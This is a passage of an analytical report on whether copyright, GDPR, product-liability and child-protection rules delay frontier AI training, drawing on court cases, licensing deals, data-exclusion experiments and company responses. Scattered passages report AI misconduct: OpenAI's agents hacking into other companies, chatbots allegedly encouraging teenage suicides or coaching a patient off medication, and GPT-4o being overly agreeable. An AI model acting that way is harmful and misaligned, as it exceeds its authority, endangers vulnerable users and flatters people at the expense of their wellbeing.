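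A week earlier, the High Court in London reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The judge then held that Stability's image generator was not an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's pictures. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

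If the London judge is right, a developer can train in a country with permissive law and sell the model in Britain. The Munich reasoning is more dangerous for developers because it applies to the finished model, wherever they trained it. But it covers only works that the model has memorised. Models memorise repeated passages more readily, so a developer might avoid much of the problem by removing duplicate texts before training. It could also buy a licence from GEMA, which proposed one to AI companies in 2024.

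### What licences cost

OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral have all signed licensing deals with publishers, according to the head of a publishers' coalition quoted in Digiday. In May 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns the paper, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That would be about $50 million a year, which is less than OpenAI now takes in over half a day. Later in 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal, reportedly with Microsoft, worth $5,000 a book for three years, half of it for the author. The $5,000 is not far from the price per book in the Anthropic settlement.

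Hwang and Levine think that licensing everything would be impossible even for the richest companies. Developers would have to work out what each text contributes, persuade very different creators to accept one price, and set up a central body to handle payments. (Levine works for the Foundation for American Innovation, which opposes copyright limits on training.)

The Anthropic settlement suggests that reaching a deal with copyright owners is easier for books, at least. The administrator delivered notices to potential owners of 99.5% of the works and expected administration to cost about $15 million in all, or roughly $31 a work. Owners of only 1,802 works opted out in time, so nearly everyone accepted the settlement's uniform price per work. However, the offer was for copying that had already happened, and the class included only registered books with a standard identification number. No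 such register exists for blog posts or forum comments, which make up much more of a typical training set.

The price also looks different at that scale. A book of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, and a large model may be trained on 15 trillion tokens. At $3,000 per book's worth of text, that much text would cost about $350 billion, more than Anthropic has even after its share sale. At a hundredth of that rate, the cost would be about $3.5 billion, close to what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI for one month of computing. Most web pages would surely sell for much less than a published book, but nobody knows how much less.

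*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) calculates what it would have cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Even at low wages, the writing would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the computing used to train the models. OpenAI spent around $500 million on final training runs in 2024, so the same ratios would give a bill between $5 billion and $500 billion. A leading developer could afford the low end but not the high end. However, these figures assume that all the text is written from scratch. Owners of existing text can sell the same article to several developers at almost no extra cost, so competition should push licence fees well below these estimates.

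The EU lets developers use most public text without paying. Its copyright law permits text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of works, unless the owner has reserved the right, for instance through a machine-readable notice to crawlers. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. An opt-out withholds data at least until the owner agrees to sell it, and the effect on a model depends on what other data is still available.

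### What a model loses without the disputed data

The most direct test is to train the same model with and without the data. Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested the effect of excluding websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025. They used 1.5-billion-parameter models, some trained from scratch and some already existing. The difference in general knowledge was close to zero, but models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine when the researchers excluded the major publishers.

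Apertus, a family of models that Swiss universities released in September 2025, applied the same principle on a larger scale. The developers removed text from sites that had opted out, even if they had collected it before the opt-out, and still had 15 trillion tokens to train on. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models at the time, but it also used much less computing power, so the gap is weak evidence of how much removing the text hurt performance.

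A rule that required permission for every text would exclude much more than opt-outs do. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), by Kandpal and colleagues, comes closer to testing such a rule. The researchers collected 8 terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, old books and computer code. They used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed web text with similar amounts of computing. Comma did well on coding and academic knowledge, but less well on common-sense questions about everyday situations.

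Openly licensed text therefore seems nearly as useful per token as the usual training mixture, but there is too little of it. Qwen3, a Chinese model only slightly larger than Comma, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and scored considerably higher. Comma's developers had already repeated parts of their collection to reach 2 trillion.

None of these experiments used a frontier model, and results from small models probably understate the loss. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is trained on only a fraction of the web, so researchers can replace an excluded site with a similar one. A frontier developer that already uses most of the good text it can find has fewer replacements. The results still make it unlikely that losing news sites and other opted-out pages would set a leading developer back much, but they don't rule out a substantial setback if it lost all unlicensed data.

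### Can developers make their own data?

Developers have been preparing for a shortage of text regardless of copyright. Hwang and Levine cite an Epoch AI projection that, on current trends, training will use up all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

Synthetic data can already replace some human-written training text. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained on a mix of tokens that was about 40% synthetic. The model beat GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that had generated much of that synthetic data, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. But GPT-4o was itself trained on human text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that quality deteriorates when each generation of models is trained mainly on the output of the last. Other researchers have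 found that mixing synthetic text with the original human text largely avoids the problem.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for success, so it can improve without examples of how a person would do them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this training raised the share of problems one of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models solved in a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, with no human-written solutions used in this stage. But the company started with a model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

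Human text therefore remains necessary at the start of training, but less so afterwards. Substitutes for it work best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. A developer that lost access to novels and newspapers would probably see its models' prose and knowledge of current affairs suffer before their coding did. People who fear that AI will soon automate AI research would rather coding suffered first.

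### Would an adverse ruling stop frontier training?

Hwang and Levine call copyright suits "an existential threat" to American AI companies. Some people who want a slowdown have hoped this is true. Since at least 2022, they have discussed paying for artists' lawsuits to establish that developers need a licence for everything they train on. The argument is that developers would then have less data, so their models would improve more slowly.

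Chhabria, who was more sympathetic to authors than Alsup, thought it was ridiculous to suggest that adverse rulings would stop the technology. He expected companies that stood to make billions or even trillions of dollars to find a way to compensate copyright owners. He is probably right about the leading developers. Most of the owners suing them want money, and a court that ruled against training could award damages for past use and leave the two sides to agree on a licence. Anthropic's settlement took about a year from the piracy ruling to final approval, and there is no public sign that it postponed a model during that time.

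A halt would require a court to forbid unlicensed training outright, refuse to suspend the order during an appeal, and apply it to models already on sale. It would also require enough owners to hold out for a price developers could not pay. Congress could change the law in the meantime, and the Justice Department's support for OpenAI suggests the present administration would want it to do so. Developers could also move their training abroad. Hwang and Levine list Japan, Singapore and Israel as countries that have changed their copyright laws to allow it. Moving would not help, however, where a court adopts the Munich court's view that the model itself is a copy.

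A less drastic ruling could still delay developers by perhaps a few months while they removed unlicensed text, negotiated with the largest rights holders and retrained a model. Later models might also be worse without that text, but the existing studies are too small to give a firm estimate of the effect.

Opponents of the licensing proposal also worry that it would favour the richest companies and developers in countries that ignore the rule. Some add that a shortage of text would push developers further towards reinforcement learning, which they consider more dangerous because a model trained with rewards may behave less predictably than one trained to imitate people. The leading developers are already investing heavily in reinforcement learning, so copyright would at most speed up the change.

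## Do privacy rules delay the models or only their release in Europe?

Much of the text that developers collect from the web, such as news reports, forum posts and staff pages, contains information about people. The GDPR gives people rights over how companies use such information. These rights have kept Meta from using one set of training data for about a year and have helped keep some products out of Europe for months. But there is no public sign that they have delayed the training of any frontier model.

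### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR requires a developer to have one of six lawful bases for using personal data. Consent is one, but no developer can obtain it from everyone whose name appears on the web. Developers therefore usually rely on legitimate interest, which allows a company to use personal data without people's consent.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how this applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must have a lawful and specific interest, such as building a chatbot. It must need the data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way of achieving it. The rights and interests of the people in the data must also not outweigh the company's interest. This last test depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, including whether they made the information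 public and whether they know it is online.

If courts ruled out legitimate interest as a basis for training, developers could lose more training data to privacy law than they do to copyright. Almost any large collection of web text contains personal data, and a licence would not solve the problem, because a newspaper cannot consent on behalf of the people in its articles. The EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can cover both training and using a model if the developer passes all three tests, but it left regulators to decide each case. Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion.

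Individuals can also object to a company's use of their data, ask it to erase the data, and have false information corrected. The right to correction matters because chatbots sometimes generate false statements about real people. A regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data, the power that comes closest to stopping a training run.

### Why a model cannot simply delete a person

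Removing one person's data from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a database. Each passage in the training data slightly changes many of the model's parameters, and later changes build on earlier ones, so nobody can simply pick out the parameters that hold one person's address. The surest way to remove a passage's influence is to train the model again without it, which for a frontier model means repeating weeks or months of work. Unlearning methods take less computation because they adjust the finished model instead, but it is hard to prove that they have removed the information and not just made it harder to extract.

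Regulators have accepted less than full removal of personal data. The EDPB's examples of safeguards include replacing real names with fake ones before training, waiting between collecting data and using it so that people have time to object, and filtering personal data out of a chatbot's answers. None of these requires a developer to retrain a model every time someone objects.

A developer can also try to show that its model is anonymous, meaning that anyone would be very unlikely to extract personal data from it, deliberately or by accident. The GDPR does not apply to the operation of such a model. In the EDPB's view, this holds even if the developer broke the law during training, although a regulator could still punish that violation. But the developer has to prove anonymity, which may be difficult for a large model that has memorised some of its training text.

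### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* (2026). The Garante cited the breach and broader concerns about transparency, age checks and the legal basis for processing the data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy.

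Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *ChatGPT* (2023), published in April, lists the regulator's conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and rely on consent or legitimate interest, rather than its contract with users, as the legal basis for training on their data. It also had to ask users their age, correct false information about people (or erase it if correction was technically impossible), and let people object to the use of their data.

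ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. According to Lewis Silkin (2023), a law firm, OpenAI had added clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to training, a setting that kept a user's conversations out of training, and a screen asking users to confirm that they were over 13 and, if minors, had a parent's consent. OpenAI warned that it might be unable to correct inaccurate information because of the models' "technical complexity", and suggested that people ask for deletion instead. The firm confirmed that the objection form worked, but could not tell whether anything happened inside the system after someone used it.

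The Garante's order interrupted ChatGPT service in Italy, but it did not require OpenAI to retrain or delete a model, or to postpone the next one. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 in mid-March, and there is no evidence that the order changed any model's training date.

The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante announced the fine in December, and ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations in collecting users personal* reported its finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". At its third-quarter 2026 pace, OpenAI takes in €15 million of revenue in under four hours.

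OpenAI did not have to pay the fine. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European office takes the lead on cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had taken on that role for OpenAI in February 2024, nine months before the fine. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training.

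Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that European regulators have issued only one fine, which no longer stands. Other national regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland, whose regulator has a reputation for being slow. In 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Irish regulator had unlawfully refused to investigate a 2018 complaint about Meta.

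### Meta's European training data

Meta's case is better evidence that privacy law can keep data from AI developers. In mid-2024 Meta announced that it would train its AI on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts, but it paused the plan in June after the Irish regulator asked it to wait. Freshfields (2025), another law firm, reports that Meta then worked with the regulator, added a way for users to object, and took technical measures to make people harder to identify. Training on the posts began on 27 May 2025, about a year later than planned.

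A German consumer organisation sought a last-minute injunction to stop Meta from using the data for AI, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected the request on 23 May. According to The Express Tribune's *Germany backs Meta's plans for AI data usage* (2025), the court held that Meta was "pursuing a legitimate end" and could use the data without consent. The judges also allowed the use of sensitive information, such as health details that people had posted publicly. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the decision "unbelievable".

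The court carried out only a preliminary review in an urgent proceeding, so its ruling does not settle the law for Europe. Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025) notes that the Irish regulator had also reached a positive decision, while Hamburg's data protection commissioner remained critical.

Meta kept training models during the pause, which delayed its use of European posts by a year but did not visibly delay a model. It released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, a month after the pause began, and Llama 4 in April 2025, shortly before it started using the posts. Meta had plenty of other text to train on, though without the posts these models may have handled European languages and culture less well. Meta had said it wanted the posts partly for that reason.

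### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have also released finished AI products later in the EU than elsewhere. The table measures each delay from the product's first public release, even if that was only in one or two countries.

| Product | First release | EU release | Delay | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | GDPR: the Irish regulator wanted more information from Google |
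| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Meta blamed European regulation, including the dispute over training data |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law |

Bard is the only case in which a regulator publicly confirmed the cause of the delay. The explanations for Meta's and Apple's delays came mainly from the companies themselves, which were arguing with the EU over regulation at the time and so had an interest in blaming regulation. Meta's explanation is also incomplete. In June 2024 it announced that it could not launch its assistant in Europe without local data, but people elsewhere had been using the assistant for nine months by then. Meta later launched it in the EU two months before it began training on European posts.

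In each case, people outside Europe were using the product while Europeans waited. The models therefore already existed, and the companies could keep improving them with what they learned from users elsewhere. None of these delays is known to have cost a company enough revenue to slow its next model.

### Orders to delete a model

The most severe privacy remedy is an order to delete a model built with unlawfully obtained data. American lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, according to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

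In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, which had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The company had 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with the data, and it later confirmed it had. The law firm Mintz (2024) lists similar settlements with WW and its children's weight-loss app Kurbo, the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

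None of these companies was developing frontier AI, and no order to delete a frontier model is publicly known. Applying the wording of the Everalbum settlement to one would be very harsh. A company could have to delete a model over a single unlawful dataset, even if the model had learned almost everything from other sources, and perhaps delete later models trained on its output too. A regulator might hesitate to destroy a product with hundreds of millions of users over a small part of its training data, particularly if a filter or a fine would protect people nearly as well.

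The FTC also seems less willing to use the remedy now. At a 2026 conference, Commissioner Mark Meador called such deletions "the more extreme measures" but did not rule them out, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. The same day, the agency announced a settlement in which the dating companies OkCupid and Match Group Americas agreed to stop allegedly deceptive data practices.

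European regulators could also order a developer to delete a model, as the FTC has. In the EDPB's view, a regulator can require the developer to erase the unlawful part of a dataset or, if that is impossible, the whole dataset, the model or both. The order has to be proportionate, and the regulator may consider whether retraining would fix the violation. If a regulator ordered a leading developer to erase a finished model, the company would have to replace it while its competitors continued. This is the clearest way for privacy law to delay a frontier company, though it would not necessarily delay frontier development as a whole.

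### Europe's plan to loosen the rules

EU governments want to make such conflicts less likely. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would write into the GDPR that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for processing personal data to develop AI. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, moved the provision into a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but is not an operative rule. Ireland took over the presidency in July and restored the provision as an article in September.

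The governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their text would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Cornelißen points out in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that many developers already do this, so the amendment would mainly reduce legal uncertainty. People would keep their right to object in specific cases.

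Critics expect a bigger change. European Law Blog argues that lawmakers would decide in advance part of what companies must now prove in each case. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems called the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The provision would cover people who have never used an AI company's products, as well as posts they wrote years or decades ago.

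The text is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. If the provision becomes law, opponents could challenge it in the EU's Court of Justice, which has struck down EU legislation on data retention before.

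## Do product-safety and child-protection rules reach the training of new models?

Product-safety and child-protection rules mostly apply to the finished product, rather than to the data a developer puts into a model, as copyright and privacy law do. A developer can therefore usually comply without changing its next training run. No American or European product-safety or child-protection rule requires approval before a company trains a general-purpose model. Companies have responded to lawsuits by adding filters and age checks and withdrawing features. But eight American states have asked courts to order more than this, and some of their requests would directly affect frontier development.

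### Where a duty can take effect

Pre-training sets a model's weights (its parameters) and gives it most of its ability. Safety training then adjusts the weights, using examples and rewards to teach the model to refuse some requests and handle others carefully. The developer builds a product around the model, with filters, warnings and parental controls, and decides who may use it.

Suppose a law requires a chatbot to respond safely to a teenager who mentions suicide. Without repeating pre-training, the developer could teach its existing model to direct the user to a crisis line, add a filter that detects such conversations, or stop serving teenagers. Safety training takes some computing and researchers' time, but far less than pre-training. The developer could also remove every mention of suicide from the pre-training text, but it would then have to train the model again from the start,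 and the new model would probably be worse at recognising distress.

| Rule | What it asks of a developer | Where it mainly takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| US injury suits | Pay for harm from a defective product | Safety training and product |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | The same, with easier proof for the injured person | Safety training and product |
| EU AI Act duties for high-risk uses | Assess and document systems for uses such as hiring | Product |
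| California's companion-chatbot law | Give warnings, respond to suicidal users, protect minors from sexual content | Product |
| Age-verification bills in Congress | Check ages and keep minors away from AI companions | Who may use it |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Answer questions about chatbots and children | Nowhere directly |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate images | Stop systems from producing them | Safety training and product |

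### What makes software defective

American product-liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause. Strict liability applies even if the manufacturer took reasonable care, while a negligence claim requires the injured person to show that the manufacturer was careless. People suing chatbot companies usually claim both, as in three suits against OpenAI described in IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

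Chatbot users' suits depend on the software's design or on missing warnings, rather than on a manufacturing defect such as a badly fitted brake in one car, because users all get much the same software. In many states, a plaintiff who challenges a design has to describe a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. California also lets a jury consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

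Plaintiffs need to show a reasonable alternative, which pushes them towards cheap fixes. A jury will more readily blame a company for leaving out a filter than for failing to rebuild its model. In a suit over the death of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, her parents allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o coached her to stop taking her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers rely on OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Under those rules, users cannot override the model's refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice carries less weight. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have made its rule on prescription advice just as strict. If they win, OpenAI would have to change a rule and some safety training, but not pre-training.

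Plaintiffs also have to prove that the defect caused the injury. This is hard when someone dies by suicide, because courts have often treated suicide as a separate decision for which nobody else is liable. A chatbot's records can help the family by showing what it wrote and when, but they cannot establish what the person would have done otherwise.

A court must first accept that software is a product. Older cases mostly involved physical objects, and judges have been reluctant to hold publishers strictly liable for the ideas in a book. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, but only where the claims concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Her ruling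 was preliminary and doesn't bind other courts, but it gave later plaintiffs a way to frame their claims.

### The suits over young users

In Judge Conway's case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had developed an intense relationship with the company's chatbots. The defendants agreed to settle her case and four others in January 2026, as Duffy (2026) reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms were not available. The settlement meant that no jury would decide whether the app was defective and no appeals court would review Conway's ruling.

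*Raine v. OpenAI* involves a frontier developer's own product. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies this and attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. There is no public sign yet of a verdict or settlement.

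Many similar suits have followed. The legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, in *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), unofficially counts around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI, though its list of state cases includes one that Pennsylvania brought against Character.AI. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reports that Google also faces a suit, which alleges that its Gemini chatbot helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide.

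Most of these plaintiffs want compensation and safer products. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, also want the court to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified its safety, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Such an order would resemble an approval requirement, but only for children's use. OpenAI could keep training models and selling them to adults while it waited for the verification.

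### What eight states want from OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws. The states allege the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and harmed children. Some also want it to delete personal data it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Deleting chat records would be a small burden on OpenAI unless the court's order also covered models trained on them, as the FTC's settlement with Everalbum did.

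Other demands concern the testing and development of models rather than a chatbot's age settings. Arkansas wants the court to halt "testing of advanced AI models until adequate safeguards are implemented", as quoted in Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) describes a further demand that OpenAI not develop models able to improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. There is no agreed way to prove such alignment. Taken literally, such an order would be a binding limit on OpenAI, because the company could not pay to avoid it or replace what the court had withheld.

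A court is unlikely to go that far. Judges normally fit an injunction to the violation, and the obvious remedy for misleading customers is an order to stop misleading them. The states' public nuisance claim against OpenAI gives them a somewhat stronger basis for such an order, because courts can use that doctrine to make a company end a danger to the community. But OpenAI would appeal, and would probably argue that one state cannot control research carried out in another. Even West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, has said that the suits are not meant to impede AI (Opsahl 2026, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*).

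The order would also apply only to OpenAI, so it would delay the frontier by at most OpenAI's lead over its closest competitor, unless other states brought the same case against every leading developer.

The states made these demands because they combined two complaints, one about harm to children and one about OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, which had hacked into other companies. The request to halt testing responds mainly to the agents, so it is weak evidence that child-protection law by itself would lead courts to interfere with training. It does show how a suit over a present harm can include a broader demand.

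### What the European rules require

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and explicitly defines software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Countries can no longer use the old directive's option to cap a manufacturer's total liability.

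The new directive also makes cases easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the claimant shows that this is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. It can also usually escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove this defence.

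The directive doesn't require developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Developers pay compensation afterwards if someone is injured, and that prospect may persuade them to test more carefully. Frontier developers could therefore face more European claims from 2027 without having to change their training schedules.

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring approval before sale. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and marking exams. Providers of systems for these uses must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and use suitable training data. Before putting a system on the market, they must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. For most of the listed uses, providers carry out the assessment themselves. AI inside products such as medical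 devices may need an outside body's approval, as the devices themselves already do.

These duties apply to a system that a company offers for a particular purpose. If a recruitment firm turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants, the firm can become the provider and take on most of the compliance work. OpenAI and Google can also forbid high-risk uses in their terms of service. The requirements on training data apply to the recruitment tool, not to everything the general-purpose model learned before the firm bought access.

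EU lawmakers have also postponed the duties, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company building hiring software gets more time, but the release of a frontier model never depended on these dates. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. If a model is large enough, its developer has to notify the European Commission, assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but these duties don't require the developer to get a licence before training.

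### Laws written for children

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a user might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must take steps to prevent sexually explicit images and must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. A company can meet nearly all of the law's requirements with reminders, filters and links to crisis services.

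Bills in Congress go further. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and would bar minors from AI companions. OpenAI has backed a different bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, which could require design changes. When Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, announced his state's suit, he complained that Congress had more than 150 such bills and had not held a committee vote on most of them, Opsahl reports. States have moved faster, but companies can challenge their laws. Google, Meta and TikTok have sued to block a separate California law on minors and addictive social media, according to Common Dreams.

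In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The order did not require the companies to stop anything, though their answers could lead to enforcement later.

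From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act bans AI-made sexual images of real people who haven't consented, and AI-made child sexual abuse material. Both fall under the Act's prohibited practices, which carry its highest fines. A developer can comply by blocking certain prompts, checking pictures before showing them to the user, and training the image generator not to undress people.

Child-protection law has reached training data in at least one case. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a public list of billions of links to captioned pictures, included links to suspected child sexual abuse material. The nonprofit behind the list took it offline and the following August published a version with 2,236 links removed. Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so a developer cannot make their use legal by paying for them. Cleaning the list took months, but the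 removed links made up less than one in a million of the total, so losing those images would hardly affect what a model could learn.

Developers of image models have occasionally gone further by choice. Stability AI removed most sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. Users complained that the model had become worse at drawing people, and the next version, released within weeks, used a less strict filter. A developer of general-purpose models might see a similar loss of quality if it removed whole subjects from its data, so it has a reason to use safety training and filters instead.

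### What the companies changed

Character.AI made the largest change. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and it did so by late November. It built its own software to estimate users' ages and brought in an outside company to verify them. The company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users, although some children presumably lied about their age. It has not published what the change cost.

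In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. It blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and it plans to close the service if it can't find a suitable buyer. The company's accounts suggest a more ordinary problem, though people who hope lawsuits will slow AI could see the bankruptcy as a success.

Character.AI took in about $5.3 million in August 2026 while losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment, iar cifrele din acte sunt un avertisment*. Between January and August it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month, which is over $4 million more than its August revenue. Even if all its other spending had gone to lawyers and settlements, legal costs would explain only about half of the loss. The company accepts in its court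 filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without legal costs, Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*.

Character.AI's failure did not take much away from frontier development either. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had returned to Google with dozens of colleagues in a $2.7 billion deal in 2024, weeks before Garcia sued, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Shazeer now works at OpenAI. Disney has hired some of the remaining technical staff and offered $20 million for a licence to the company's technology. Character.AI's listed liabilities, at most $100 million according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, are less than OpenAI takes in each day.

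OpenAI made several smaller changes. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. In January 2026 it began using software that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor from signals such as its active hours and the user's stated age. If the software cannot tell, ChatGPT treats the user as under 18, and adults can correct a mistake by proving their age. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of these protections do not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), and it wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they do.

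The company also changed its models. In October 2025 it reported that it had retrained GPT-5's responses to people in distress with help from more than 170 mental-health experts, and that unsatisfactory answers had fallen by 65–80% in its own tests. It did this about two months after GPT-5's release, without training a new model from scratch. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Critics had found that model too eager to agree with users, and several of the suits concern it. OpenAI had already replaced it with newer models, so retiring it probably freed some computing capacity.

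OpenAI has not published the cost of any of this. It postponed allowing erotic conversations for adults, partly to improve its age prediction first, but that was a product feature rather than a new model. It released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, within four months of the Raine suit, so any delay to its models must have been short. The slowdown it announced in August 2026 followed the hacking by its agents.

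A public scandal led xAI to restrict its chatbot Grok. In late 2025 and early 2026, users generated large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, often by asking Grok to undress people in photographs on the social network X. On 9 January the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics called inadequate. Within a week it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

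The speed of the change suggests that xAI adjusted filters and permissions rather than building a new image model. Investors still backed the company, which announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, in the middle of the scandal. There is no public evidence that the episode changed the release date of a Grok model.

In all three cases, a delay of a few weeks could have stayed hidden. But the companies had an obvious motive to mention any long delay, since they were arguing against heavy regulation at the time.

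### How lawsuits and age limits could do more

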